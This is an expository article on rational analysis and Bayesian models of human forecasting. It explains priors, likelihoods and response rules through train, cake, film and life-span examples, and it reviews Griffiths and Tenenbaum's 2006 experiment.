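# Rational analysis of human forecasts: how Bayesian models of judgement are built, fitted and tested

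## What rational analysis is and what a Bayesian forecasting model contains

Rational analysis is a method in cognitive science that explains a kind of human thinking by the problem it solves. The researcher states the problem, works out the best solution and compares that solution with what people do. John R. Anderson introduced the term in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) and applied the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. Other psychologists have since extended it to forecasts, including those of how long something will last. The best solution to a forecasting problem is usually a Bayesian model, which combines what a person already believes about a class of events with what they have observed of the current one.

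*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) opens by asking how long a train trip will take in total if the train has been travelling for 20 minutes. Most people could answer easily, even though the elapsed time does not determine the total. Fifteen minutes is impossible, and three hours is a poor guess on a suburban line but a fair one on a cross-country express. A good answer therefore depends on how long such trips usually last and on what can be inferred about this trip from the elapsed time. It also depends on which mistakes matter, since someone who has to meet the train would rather guess too short than too long. Psychologists write the elapsed time as t and the total the forecaster is trying to predict as t_total.

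### Anderson's six steps

*The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) sets out the procedure in six steps, which apply to the train as follows.

1. State the goal precisely. Here it is to name a total as close as possible to the true one.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which people have adapted. For the train this means the spread of trip lengths, and the way people come to learn of a trip that is already under way.
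3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on computation. The usual forecasting model assumes none.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be best under the first three assumptions.
5. Compare that behaviour with the evidence.
6. If the predictions are off, revise the assumptions and start again.

Anderson's own worked example was memory, where the method explains how forgetting, an apparent defect, can be useful. The goal is to have memories available when a person needs them. To model the environment, Anderson needed to know how the past use of a fact predicts its future use. Nobody can record every fact people recall in daily life, so Anderson borrowed a statistical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and are borrowed less as they age. The model assumes little about computation. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*,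 describe it as a search through memories one at a time, each requiring a fixed effort. The best policy is to stop searching once the probability that the next memory is needed, multiplied by the gain from retrieving it, is less than that effort. Old and little-used memories are the first to meet this condition, and the model yields a forgetting curve of roughly the shape that experiments find.

Anderson says the theory lies in the first three steps, which he calls the framing of the problem. The remaining steps are derivation and testing. In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) also says that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment, not from an assumed structure of the mind. This has a practical advantage, because a researcher can check claims about the environment without testing anybody. Anderson did not base the general premise that thinking is well adapted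 on evolution, which in many cases does not optimise. He treated it as a hypothesis to be judged by the success of the theories built on it.

A researcher who may keep revising the assumptions, as the sixth step allows, can perhaps make any behaviour look rational. Critics call the results "just-so stories", as the entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, because the theorist makes up an environment to fit the data. Anderson's model of memory partly meets this objection, because words recur in *New York Times* headlines in much the pattern it assumes. Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, reply more generally that a rational explanation has to meet the ordinary standards of science, so its assumptions must be simple and plausible on independent grounds. The strength of that reply depends on how well the assumptions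 have been independently checked. Forecasts of duration are a favourable case, because researchers can check the assumptions against records of life spans and train trips.

### What a computational-level model leaves open

Anderson got the idea of starting with the problem from David Marr, who studied vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

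The top level, the computational level, covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer where they began. Together these conditions define addition, so addition is what the register should compute. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level covers the hardware. An electronic register and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure using very different materials.

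Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely. Knowing that a cash register adds doesn't tell you whether it works in decimal or binary. A Bayesian forecasting model belongs to the top level, so it specifies the total a person should name, given their beliefs and an observation, but not how they reach it. One passenger might weigh many possible trip lengths, another might recall three or four earlier journeys and name the middle one, and a third might use a rule of thumb that suits the line. If all three name 50 minutes, the model fits them equally well.

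The best solution to a forecasting problem can explain why a forecaster does well even if the forecaster never computes it. Chater and Oaksford illustrate this with Marr's analogy that aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, even though birds know no aerodynamics. Such a model leaves some things unexplained. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, give the example of a response that takes 450 milliseconds on average, which a theory at this level is unlikely to predict.

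An old finding about memory shows how the levels differ in practice. People are slower to recognise a sentence they have studied, such as "The lawyer is in the park", the more other facts they have learned about the lawyer. Anderson had earlier explained this by a mechanism in which activation spreads along every path from the concept "lawyer", so more paths mean less activation for each. The rational analysis explains it without a network, by how probable each fact is. If someone has learned n facts about the lawyer, each is the relevant one with probability 1/n when the word "lawyer" appears, and a well-adapted memory should favour probable facts. A 1976 experiment separated probability from the number of facts by testing some facts more often than others, and Anderson reports that probability mattered, not the number of facts. The brain may still use activation to keep track of that probability.

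### Bayes' rule and the four parts of the model

For forecasts, the fourth of Anderson's steps is usually an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the right way to revise a belief in the light of an observation. For the train it reads:

P(t_total | t) = P(t | t_total) × P(t_total) / P(t)

The vertical bar means "given". P(t_total) is the prior, the probability that a person gives to each possible total before learning anything about the present trip. P(t | t_total) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if that total were the true one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that the person gives to each total after taking the observation into account. P(t) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the possible totals, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add to one.

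Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis is probable only if both are reasonably high. Griffiths and his co-authors illustrate this with a friend who is coughing. Lung cancer often causes coughing but is rare, while stomach flu is common but seldom causes coughing. A cold is common and often causes coughing, so it is the most probable of the three explanations.

The same reasoning applies to the train. Suppose a friend takes three kinds of train trip, which last 30, 50 and 100 minutes, and calls once per trip at a random moment. Today the friend calls and says the train left 20 minutes ago. The listener gives the three trips prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, based on past experience. A call from the 30-minute train is equally likely to come in any minute of the trip, so the chance that it comes in the twentieth is 1 in 30. For the 100-minute train, the chance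 is 1 in 100.

| Total trip | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.30 | 1/30 | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| 50 minutes | 0.40 | 1/50 | 0.008 | 0.38 |
| 100 minutes | 0.30 | 1/100 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.021 | 1.00 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.021. The listener initially thought the 50-minute train was the most probable but now leans towards the 30-minute one, because a shorter trip has fewer minutes in which the call could have come, so each is more probable. If the friend had said 40 minutes, the likelihood for the 30-minute train would have been zero, and the other two would have shared the probability, with 0.73 for the 50-minute train and 0.27 for the 100-minute one.

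The table uses a random-encounter likelihood, which assumes that the forecaster comes upon the event at a random moment in its course. This gives 1/t_total for every total of at least t. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) use it to predict how long a man will live from his age when we meet him, on the simplifying assumption that we are equally likely to meet him at any point in his life. Their prior comes from actuarial records. In Orr's example, the prior comes from a passenger called Pat, who knows the route and remembers the distribution of past trip times.

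The posterior gives the listener three probabilities, but the friend wants one number. The model therefore needs a fourth part, a response rule, which turns the posterior into a single answer. Different rules give different answers here. The most probable total is 30 minutes. The median, the trip length at which the probabilities added up from the shortest trip first pass one half, is 50. The mean is just under 48, which is not the trip length of any train on the line. Griffiths and Tenenbaum take the median as their model's forecast, while Orr takes the mean.

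### From error-prone heuristics to Bayesian forecasts

Psychologists were comparing people's judgements with Bayes' rule long before Anderson. The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the first proposals to the 1950s. Early experiments found that people revise their beliefs in the direction the rule requires, but too slowly. In the 1970s, however, experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed systematic errors in judgements of probability, such as neglecting how common a thing is. They attributed these errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes mislead. Many psychologists came to see judgement as a set of error-prone rules of thumb.

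The Bayesian approach revived when researchers began to study different tasks. In 1987 Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to work out how any intelligent creature should generalise from one object to another, a problem that doesn't require anyone to state a probability. Anderson broadened this into rational analysis. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that a well-known "error" in logical reasoning looks sensible if the task is treated as a search for informative evidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum applied this approach to forecasting. They contrasted the claim that people ignore prior probabilities in their judgements with other researchers' reports of near-optimal perception and memory, and found that students' everyday predictions were mostly close to the Bayesian ones. Researchers still disagree about how much can be inferred about human rationality from this result.

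Another, more practical reason to model forecasts at the computational level is that the data often allow little else. Marr noted that algorithms differ most visibly in how they fail when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Evidence about mental steps therefore tends to come from experiments that create these conditions on purpose, which surveys and forecasting tournaments rarely do. Orr studied predictions of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak, made by users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. He had 401 usable predictions from 39 people, half of whom had made three or fewer. Orr calls these data "impoverished" because they offered little beyond the predictions, and he adopted rational analysis as a first step for that reason. He could still apply the model because it needs an elapsed time and a forecast, and he could obtain both from the dates once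 he had fixed a starting date for the wave.

Having few forecasts is also a problem at this level, because different combinations of the four parts can produce the same answer. Suppose the listener in the train example says 50 minutes, the median of the posterior in the table. A second listener who expects more long trips, and gives the three trains prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, would also say 50 if they reported the mean. A single forecast cannot distinguish the two listeners, but a second call at 40 minutes would, because the first would still say 50 and the second would say 70.

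## Stating the problem and choosing the likelihood

In the train example, the forecast depended on the friend calling at a random moment. Suppose instead that the friend calls on every trip exactly 20 minutes after departure, when the train leaves a long tunnel and the phone picks up a signal. The listener hears the same words, but all three trains take longer than 20 minutes, so the call was certain to come whichever one the friend had taken and gives no reason to favour the shorter trains. The listener should keep the original probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which make the 50-minute train the most probable. The posterior mean rises from just under 48 minutes to 59.

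Both versions have the same elapsed time, prior and response rule. Only the likelihood differs, because it describes how the forecaster learned the elapsed time. A modeller has to specify this while stating the problem, before comparing people's forecasts with the model.

### Meeting an event at a random moment

The random-encounter likelihood assumes that every moment between the start and the end of an event is equally likely to be the moment of observation. Its graph is a flat strip running from 0 to t_total. The strip's area must equal 1, because the observation has to fall somewhere in the event, and its width is t_total, so its height is 1/t_total. The strip is therefore taller for a 30-minute trip than for a 100-minute trip, which is why the random call favoured the shorter trip.

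Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) compare this assumption to an argument by J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) took the idea that an observer's location is not special and applied it to time. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, repeats Gott's story of how the argument began, on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott happened to see the Wall while travelling around Europe, so the visit was "random in time". Gott then imagined the Wall's whole history divided into four quarters.

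A random visit has an even chance of falling in the middle two quarters of the Wall's history. At the start of that stretch, a quarter of the history has passed, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. The Wall was eight years old in 1969, so it had an even chance of lasting between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more. It fell in 1989, 20 years after the visit. This supports the argument only weakly, because an interval of this kind should contain the answer half the time.

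A safer prediction needs a much wider interval. Gott writes in *Space Longevity* that an observer at a random point has a 95% chance of being in the middle 95% of the period in which the thing can be observed. An observer in that middle 95% is between 1/40 and 39/40 of the way through, so the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. For the Wall in 1969, this gives a remaining time of between about two and a half months and 312 years.

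Gott's argument does not include an explicit prior, but it gives the same answers as Bayes' rule with a random-encounter likelihood and a prior proportional to 1/t_total. That prior does not suit every quantity. If someone meets a 60-year-old man at random, the rule gives him an even chance of living past 120. Caves finds some truth in Gott's proposal but denies that it has universal predictive power. The example suggests that it may be reasonable to assume the meeting came at a random point in the man's life, but not to ignore what everybody knows about life spans. A Bayesian forecasting model can keep the random-encounter likelihood and use a prior that reflects such knowledge.

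The random-encounter likelihood also requires a prior that counts events as observers encounter them. Suppose that a railway runs equal numbers of 30-minute and 90-minute trains, and a researcher phones a passenger on a train picked at random from those now running. The researcher is three times as likely to reach someone on a long trip, because three times as many long trips are under way at any moment. But once a long trip has been picked, the call is only a third as likely to fall in any given minute of it. These effects cancel, so a passenger who has been travelling for 20 minutes is equally likely to be on either train. The random-encounter likelihood is therefore correct here only if the prior has three long trains to every short one. If the prior comes from the timetable, which lists equal numbers, the likelihood of "20 minutes" should be the same for both trains.

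The life-span example has this problem, since a man who lives to 95 can be met over more years than one who dies at 50. The effect is small here because the prior is narrow. For life spans, Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. For a man of 18, the median forecast is about 71 years under the random-encounter likelihood and 75 if the likelihood is the same for every possible life span. The choice matters far more for quantities that vary more widely, such as the takings of films.

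### Watching from the start

The still-going likelihood applies when the forecaster knows only that the event has not ended by time t. For example, a passenger who boarded a train at departure is certain to still be on it at minute 20 if the trip lasts longer than 20 minutes, and certain not to be if it is shorter. The likelihood is therefore 1 for every total duration above t and 0 for the rest. The posterior is the prior with the impossible durations removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

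At minute 40 of the train example, this likelihood rules out the 30-minute train and leaves the other two in the same proportion as before, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. The mean is 71 minutes, compared with 64 after a random call at minute 40, when the probabilities were 0.73 and 0.27. The watcher expects a longer trip because still being on board at minute 40 is just as likely on a long trip as on a medium one.

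In Orr's example, a passenger named Pat has been on the train from the beginning, yet Orr gives Pat the random-encounter likelihood. That can be defended if another passenger asks Pat about the trip once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in it. It is harder to defend when Orr then imagines Pat answering once a minute, because those moments follow a schedule that does not depend on the length of the trip.

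A similar doubt applies to a question in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 experiment. Participants imagined calling a box office to book tickets and being on hold for some minutes, then predicted the total wait. A caller is present from the start of the wait, so the still-going likelihood seems the natural choice, but the model used the random-encounter likelihood, as it did for the other questions.

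### From the likelihood to a forecast

A power-law prior shows how much the choice of likelihood can matter. Under this prior, the probability of each total is proportional to t_total^(−γ), where the exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly large totals become rare. Film takings roughly follow such a law, since most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones.

The formula also covers several observations. Suppose a train takes the same time every day, and a friend on board calls at a random moment on each of three days, reporting 12, 31 and 20 minutes elapsed. Given the total, the calls are independent, so their probabilities multiply to (1/t_total)³. For n such observations the likelihood is (1/t_total)^n, as long as the total is at least as large as the largest observation, here 31. The other two values don't affect the likelihood, but the number of calls does. Orr uses the same expression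 and credits its derivation to a later paper by Griffiths and Tenenbaum.

Write m for the largest observation. The median forecast then takes three steps.

1. Multiply the prior by the likelihood. The posterior is proportional to t_total^(−γ) × t_total^(−n) = t_total^(−(γ+n)) for totals of at least m, and zero below that.
2. Find the probability that the total exceeds some value x. Integrating the posterior from x upwards gives a quantity proportional to x^(−(γ+n−1)). Dividing by the same integral from m upwards gives P(t_total > x) = (m/x)^(γ+n−1).
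3. Set this probability to one half and solve for x. The median forecast is m × 2^(1/(γ+n−1)).

With a single random encounter, n is 1 and the forecast is 2^(1/γ) times the elapsed time, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum derive in their appendix. When n is 0, the likelihood is 1 for every possible total, so the formula also covers the still-going case if m is the time elapsed so far.

Using the power law that best fitted the records of film takings, their model predicted a total about 50% above the current figure. This corresponds to a γ of about 1.71, for which the formula gives the following forecasts.

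| What the forecaster has to go on | n | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The event is still going | 0 | 2.65 × elapsed time |
| One random encounter | 1 | 1.50 × elapsed time |
| Two independent random encounters | 2 | 1.29 × largest observation |
| Three | 3 | 1.21 × largest observation |
| Ten | 10 | 1.07 × largest observation |

Suppose two people hold the same beliefs about films, and both know that a particular film has made $40 million. If one of them heard the figure by chance, that person should predict a total of $60 million. If the other has followed the film since it opened, and knows only that it has reached $40 million and is still earning, that person should predict about $106 million.

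Further encounters lower the forecast because they make a large total less probable. If the train in the example took 90 minutes, a single random call would come within the first 31 minutes about a third of the time, but all three would do so only about 4% of the time. With this power law as the prior, the forecast is about 46 minutes after a single call at minute 31 and about 37 minutes after all three calls.

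The formula gives no median when γ + n is 1 or less, because the posterior then puts so much weight on very large totals that its probabilities do not have a finite sum. Gott's rule corresponds to γ = 1, which gives a forecast of twice the elapsed time for one random encounter. With the same prior, an observer who has watched the event from the start, and so uses the still-going likelihood, has no median forecast.

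Because γ and n enter the formula only as a sum, an error in one can be offset by an error in the other without changing the forecasts. A γ of 1.71 with one random encounter gives the same forecasts as a γ of 2.71 with the still-going likelihood. More generally, for a prior of any shape, the random-encounter likelihood gives the same posterior as the still-going likelihood with that prior divided by t_total.

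This affects what one can conclude from the on-hold question. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no agreed record of real waiting times, so they worked backwards from the participants' answers and found that a power law with a γ of 2.43 fitted best. If callers reason as people who have been waiting from the start, the same answers imply a γ of 3.43. With a γ of 2.43, about one in 27 of the waits that last more than a minute also last more than ten, compared with about one in 270 with a γ of 3.43. The finding that people's expectations follow a power law holds either way, but the fitted exponent depends on a likelihood that the wording of the question does not clearly support.

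### Why sample size counts for examples as well as durations

The same mathematics applies when people learn what a word or a category covers. *Bayesian models of inductive learning*, a set of tutorial slides by Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp, describes a game in which people see some numbers between 1 and 100 that a computer program accepts, and judge which others it will accept. When the 20 participants had seen only the number 60, their judgements were spread widely. After 60, 80, 10 and 30 they settled on multiples of 10, and after 60, 52, 57 and 55 they settled on numbers near those.

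The likelihood explains why people did not settle on even numbers, although all the numbers in the second set are even. The range contains 50 even numbers and only 10 multiples of 10. If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, any particular multiple of 10 is five times as probable under the rule "multiples of 10" as under the rule "even numbers". After four examples the ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625 to 1. The slides call this the size principle, and the size of the category has the same role as t_total does for durations.

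Like the random-encounter likelihood, the principle depends on how the examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank (2018) explain it with a learner working out what the word "cabai" means. If the word meant any pepper, several independent examples would be unlikely to all be chilli peppers, so a learner who sees only chillies should suspect that it means only chillies. This inference assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples come from the set of things the word names. But if the speaker had only chillies in the kitchen to point at, the examples would all be chillies under either meaning. The learner can then rule out meanings that exclude chillies, but the examples give no reason to prefer the narrow meaning to the broad one. Similarly, for a passenger who has been on the train all along, the time elapsed rules out trips shorter than that but gives no reason to prefer a short trip to a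 long one among the rest.

### Looking again at the same event

Repeated observations of one event seldom count as independent. Suppose somebody comes across a street protest at a random moment, 20 hours after it began, and looks again an hour later. The first observation has a likelihood of 1/t_total. Unless the protest has ended, it must be 21 hours old at the second look, so the second observation has a probability of 1 for every total above 21 hours. Multiplying the two gives 1/t_total again, so n is still 1. The second look only raises the elapsed time and rules out totals between 20 and 21 hours.

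Treating such looks as independent gives absurd forecasts, because checking on a protest more often makes the forecast shorter even though it doesn't affect how long the protest lasts. Suppose the observer looks every hour until hour 40, making 21 looks in all, and that protests follow the same power law as film takings. At hour 40, the forecast total is 60 hours with n = 1 but just over 41 hours with n = 21, which leaves about an hour and 20 minutes. Someone who looked every minute would expect the protest to end almost at once.

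The moments of observation must be independent of one another given the total. Calls on three separate days from a train that always takes the same time meet this condition. So do calls from two friends on the same trip if each chooses a moment at random without consulting the other. If both friends read the time off the same station clock at the same moment, their reports count as one observation.

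*Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2011) reports five experiments that examined whether people draw this distinction. They covered the effects of prior knowledge and of having several observations, as well as the difference between independent and dependent observations, using both written descriptions of prediction problems and direct experience of them. People combined what they already knew with what they observed in a way that was consistent with the Bayesian model. According to Orr, the results suggested that people treated dependent observations as if n were about 1, which Orr takes as provisional evidence that people are sensitive to how observations arise.

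Varying the number of observations is a stronger test than giving people only one. A person who always adds half to the latest figure would match the Bayesian forecast for films perfectly after one random encounter, without any Bayesian reasoning. After three encounters the model adds only about a fifth to the largest figure, and after ten only 7%, so the person's forecasts would no longer match. Applying the rule to the average of the observations would also fail to match, because the model uses only the largest observation and the number of observations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that their results rule out some simple heuristics. They do not claim to have found the procedure that people follow, though they suggest some mechanisms that might lead to a fuller account of it.

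### Questions to ask before choosing

A modeller can start by asking why the forecaster learned the elapsed time when they did. The questions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum put to students in 2006 show how much the wording can settle. In one, the participant pays a surprise visit to a friend who has been watching a film for 30 minutes. The participant did not know when the film began, so the modeller can reasonably assume that the visit came at a random point in it. In another, the participant hears what a film has earned but not how long it has been running, a clue that could change the answer.

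Sometimes the moment is neither random nor independent of the total. In the question about poems, a friend reads out a favourite line, says that it is line 5, and asks how long the poem is. The model assumes that a favourite line is equally likely to fall anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis examine this assumption in the *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* If readers tend to love opening lines, line 5 is about as probable in a poem of 200 lines as in one of 20, and the likelihood should be nearly flat. If they tend to love closing lines, the poem probably ends soon after line 5. Neither of the two standard likelihoods fits the second case, so the modeller would have to build one from data on which lines people choose.

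The modeller should then check whether the prior counts events as they occur or as forecasters meet them, how many of the observations are independent, and whether the forecaster can tell that the event is still going. Both likelihoods give a probability of zero to totals below t, so neither can account for a forecast below t. Orr removed two such forecasts from the epidemic data as impossible under the theory. With a train, such an answer can only be a mistake, but it may be a sensible belief about the peak of an epidemic, because a peak becomes clear only after it has passed.

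A model with the wrong likelihood can still fit the forecasts well, since a different prior can make up for the error. A sign of the error is that the recovered prior, meaning the prior a person would need in order to give the forecasts they gave, changes when only the manner of observation has changed. Suppose one group of people hears about films by chance, another has followed them from their opening, and both groups have the same prior, with a γ of 1.71. If the modeller applies the random-encounter likelihood to everyone, they will recover a γ of 1.71 from the first group's forecasts but 0.71 from the second group's. Another fault, such as a wrong response rule, could also distort the recovered priors, but it would produce this gap only if it affected the two groups differently.

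If people look at one event three times and sensibly treat this as a single observation, they will predict 1.5 times the latest figure. A modeller who miscounts the looks as three observations, setting n to 3, will then recover a γ of −0.29. This would imply that people believe larger totals are more common than smaller ones, however large the totals get.

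## Choosing the prior and deriving what people should predict

Inferring people's prior from their forecasts can hide a mistake in the likelihood. A modeller can instead take the prior from real-world records and fix it before looking at any forecasts. If people's forecasts then match the model's predictions, the match cannot come from adjusting the prior to fit them.

### Taking a prior from records

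The simplest method is to use the records themselves as the prior. Suppose a recipe book has ten cakes, of which four bake for 30 minutes, two for 40, three for 60 and one for 90. A visitor walks into a kitchen and sees from the timer that a cake has been in the oven for 35 minutes. The forecast takes three steps, using the random-encounter likelihood and the median as the response rule.

1. Discard the recipes that take less than 35 minutes, which leaves six.
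2. Give each remaining recipe a weight of 1 divided by its baking time. The two 40-minute cakes get 0.050 between them, the three 60-minute cakes also get 0.050, and the 90-minute cake gets 0.011.
3. Add up the weights, starting with the shortest recipe, until they pass half of the total. The total is 0.111. The 40-minute cakes bring the sum to 0.050, just short of half, and the 60-minute cakes take it past, so the forecast is 60 minutes.

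Repeating the steps for other elapsed times gives the prediction function, which maps each elapsed time to the model's forecast. For this recipe book, the function is a staircase, with a forecast of 30 minutes until the timer reaches 30, 60 until it reaches 60, and then 90.

The hard part is deciding which records to use. Marcus and Davis (2013) warn that real-world frequencies can depend heavily on the data set and the sampling method. For the running times of films, Griffiths and Tenenbaum used 233 films that had made the top ten between 1998 and 2003, but a friend at home may be watching something older or more obscure. Ongoing events cause another difficulty. If a modeller treats the years sitting politicians have served so far as their total time in office, the prior will favour short careers too much, but leaving those politicians out may remove some of the longest careers.

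Griffiths and Tenenbaum's bell curve for life spans ignores deaths in infancy, but this gap is harmless because the youngest man in their questions was 18 and the likelihood rules out any life span shorter than the man's current age. A shortage of similar events is more serious. Orr used the same 2006 model directly to study forecasts of the Omicron peak, but there was no table of several hundred comparable waves from which to estimate a prior.

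### Three kinds of prior and the forecasts they give

Many records roughly follow a simple formula, which shows what pattern of forecasts to look for. Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked out the patterns for three families of prior.

Film takings roughly follow a power law, so the forecast is the constant multiple already derived, 2^(1/γ) times the current figure. For a film that has taken $40 million so far, the forecast is about $60 million. The multiple stays the same because a power law has the same form at every scale. Under the power law fitted to films, three-quarters of the films that pass $10 million go on to pass $15 million, and the same proportion of those that pass $100 million go on to pass $150 million. The current figure therefore shows roughly how big a film is, but not what fraction of its final takings it has reached.

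Very short reigns and political careers are uncommon, moderate ones are common, and very long ones are much rarer than they would be under a power law. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe them with an Erlang distribution, in which the probability of each total is proportional to t_total × e^(−t_total/β). The parameter β (beta) is the most common total, and the mean is twice β. For the pharaohs of ancient Egypt, β is about 9.34 years, which implies a mean reign of just under 19 years.

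1. Multiply the prior by the likelihood, 1/t_total. The two factors of t_total cancel, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−t_total/β) for totals of at least t, and zero below that.
2. Integrate the posterior from some value x upwards and divide by the same integral from t upwards. This gives P(t_total > x) = e^(−(x − t)/β).
3. Set this probability to one half and solve for x. The median forecast is t + β ln 2, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693.

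The model therefore adds the same amount regardless of the elapsed time. For pharaohs it adds 9.34 × 0.693, or about 6.5 years, so the predicted total reign is about 17.5 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 and about 29.5 for one who has ruled for 23. The amount is constant because, under the exponential curve left after the first step, a reign has the same chance of ending in each further year, however long it has lasted.

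The third family is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which describes life spans. The forecast has no simple formula, so the modeller has to calculate it numerically, using the same method as for the cakes but replacing the number of recipes with the height of the bell curve at each life span. The median forecast is about 71 years for a man of 18, 85 for a man of 75 and 101 for a man of 96.

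When the man is 18, nearly all the life spans in the prior are still possible, so the forecast stays close to the mean of 75. By 75, he has outlived about half of the distribution, so the forecast must rise. At 96, only the upper tail is left, and it falls so steeply that the model predicts just five more years.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum show that a forecaster who applied the film rule to human lifespans would predict that a 10-year-old girl will live to 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather to 112.

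### Telling a wrong family from a wrong parameter

A forecast from a single elapsed time cannot show which kind of prior a person has. The table compares the forecasts from the bell curve with those of two other forecasters. One multiplies every age by 1.13, as a power-law prior requires, and the other adds ten years, as an Erlang prior requires. Each number is set to give the right answer for a man of 75.

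| Current age | Bell curve | Constant multiple | Constant addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 71 | 20 | 28 |
| 39 | 72 | 44 | 49 |
| 61 | 77 | 69 | 71 |
| 75 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 83 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| 96 | 101 | 109 | 106 |

The three forecasters make the same prediction for men of 75 and similar predictions for men over 70, so a researcher can tell them apart more easily by asking about younger men. The difference is clearer in the predicted years remaining, which is the predicted lifespan minus the current age. These years fall from 53 at age 18 to 5 at age 96 with the bell curve, rise in proportion to age with a power law, and stay the same with an Erlang prior. Changing the multiple in the power-law prediction or the number of years added in the Erlang prediction cannot turn one of these patterns into another.

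A person may also have the right kind of prior with the wrong parameter. The pattern then survives, but the forecasts are off in a way that depends on the family:

- With a power law, the error grows in proportion to the elapsed value. Someone who thinks blockbusters are more common than they are, and has a γ of 1.2 instead of 1.71, will multiply by 1.78 instead of 1.5. The forecast is then less than $2 million too high for a film at $6 million and about $28 million too high for one at $100 million.
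- With an Erlang prior, every forecast is off by the same amount.
- With a bell curve, the error shrinks as the elapsed time grows. Someone who puts the mean life span at 85 instead of 75 will be about ten years too high for a man of 18 but less than two years too high for a man of 96, because by then the current age largely settles the answer.

### The 2006 experiment

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether people's forecasts have these patterns. They put short questions to two groups of undergraduates, in booklets that also contained unrelated experiments. One group, of 208 students, answered questions about film takings, poems, life spans, pharaohs and marriages. The other group, of 142, answered questions about film running times, members of the US House of Representatives, cakes, time on hold and, again, marriages. The researchers asked the students for their intuitions and told them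 not to make complicated calculations.

Each student gave one forecast per topic, based on one of five elapsed values that the researchers assigned at random. Students therefore could not work out a rule from one question and apply it to another about the same topic. The researchers discarded answers that were not numbers or were impossibly low, then took the median answer at each elapsed value. The curve for each topic joins these medians, each of which comes from a different group of students.

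| Topic | Shape of the records | Records used for the prior | Elapsed values | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | Power law | 5,302 films | $1, 6, 10, 40 and 100 million | 174 |
| Length of a poem | Power law | 1,000 poems | Lines 2, 5, 12, 32 and 67 | 197 |
| Life span | Gaussian | A complete life table | 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 years | 197 |
| Film running time | Gaussian | 233 films | 30, 60, 80, 95 and 110 minutes | 136 |
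| Time in the House | Erlang | 2,150 members since 1945 | 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 years | 130 |
| Pharaoh's reign | Erlang | 126 pharaohs | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 years | 191 |
| Baking time of a cake | Irregular | 619 recipes | 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70 minutes | 126 |
| Time on hold | Disputed | None | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 minutes | 158 |

Each median therefore rests on about 25 to 40 answers. (The figure of 158 for time on hold is larger than the group of 142 that answered the question, and the paper does not explain why.)

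For the first five topics in the table, Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe the students' forecasts as "indistinguishable" from those of the Bayesian model. The curves had very different shapes for the three kinds of prior, as the model predicts. The researchers took the priors from the records, used the same likelihood and response rule throughout, and fitted nothing to the answers on these topics, so the model could easily have failed to match them.

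Michael Frank's blog post *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) compares the 2006 results with two later repeats of the experiment, one by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers and one by a student in Frank's class. Frank found that the three sets of data agreed closely in their numerical values as well as in the shapes of their curves. This confirms what students answer, but not the explanation of why they answer that way.

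### What the curves say about prior knowledge

The shape of the curve changed with the topic. Two of the questions used the same five numbers, 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23, as a pharaoh's years on the throne in one case and a caller's minutes on hold in the other. The curve that best fitted the answers about pharaohs adds about 12 to each number, while the one that best fitted the answers about waiting multiplies each by 1.33. One year on the throne therefore becomes about 13 years, but one minute on hold becomes about 1.3 minutes. Psychologists who held that people neglect prior probabilities would not have expected this difference, because a rule that used only the number in the question would give the same answer to both.

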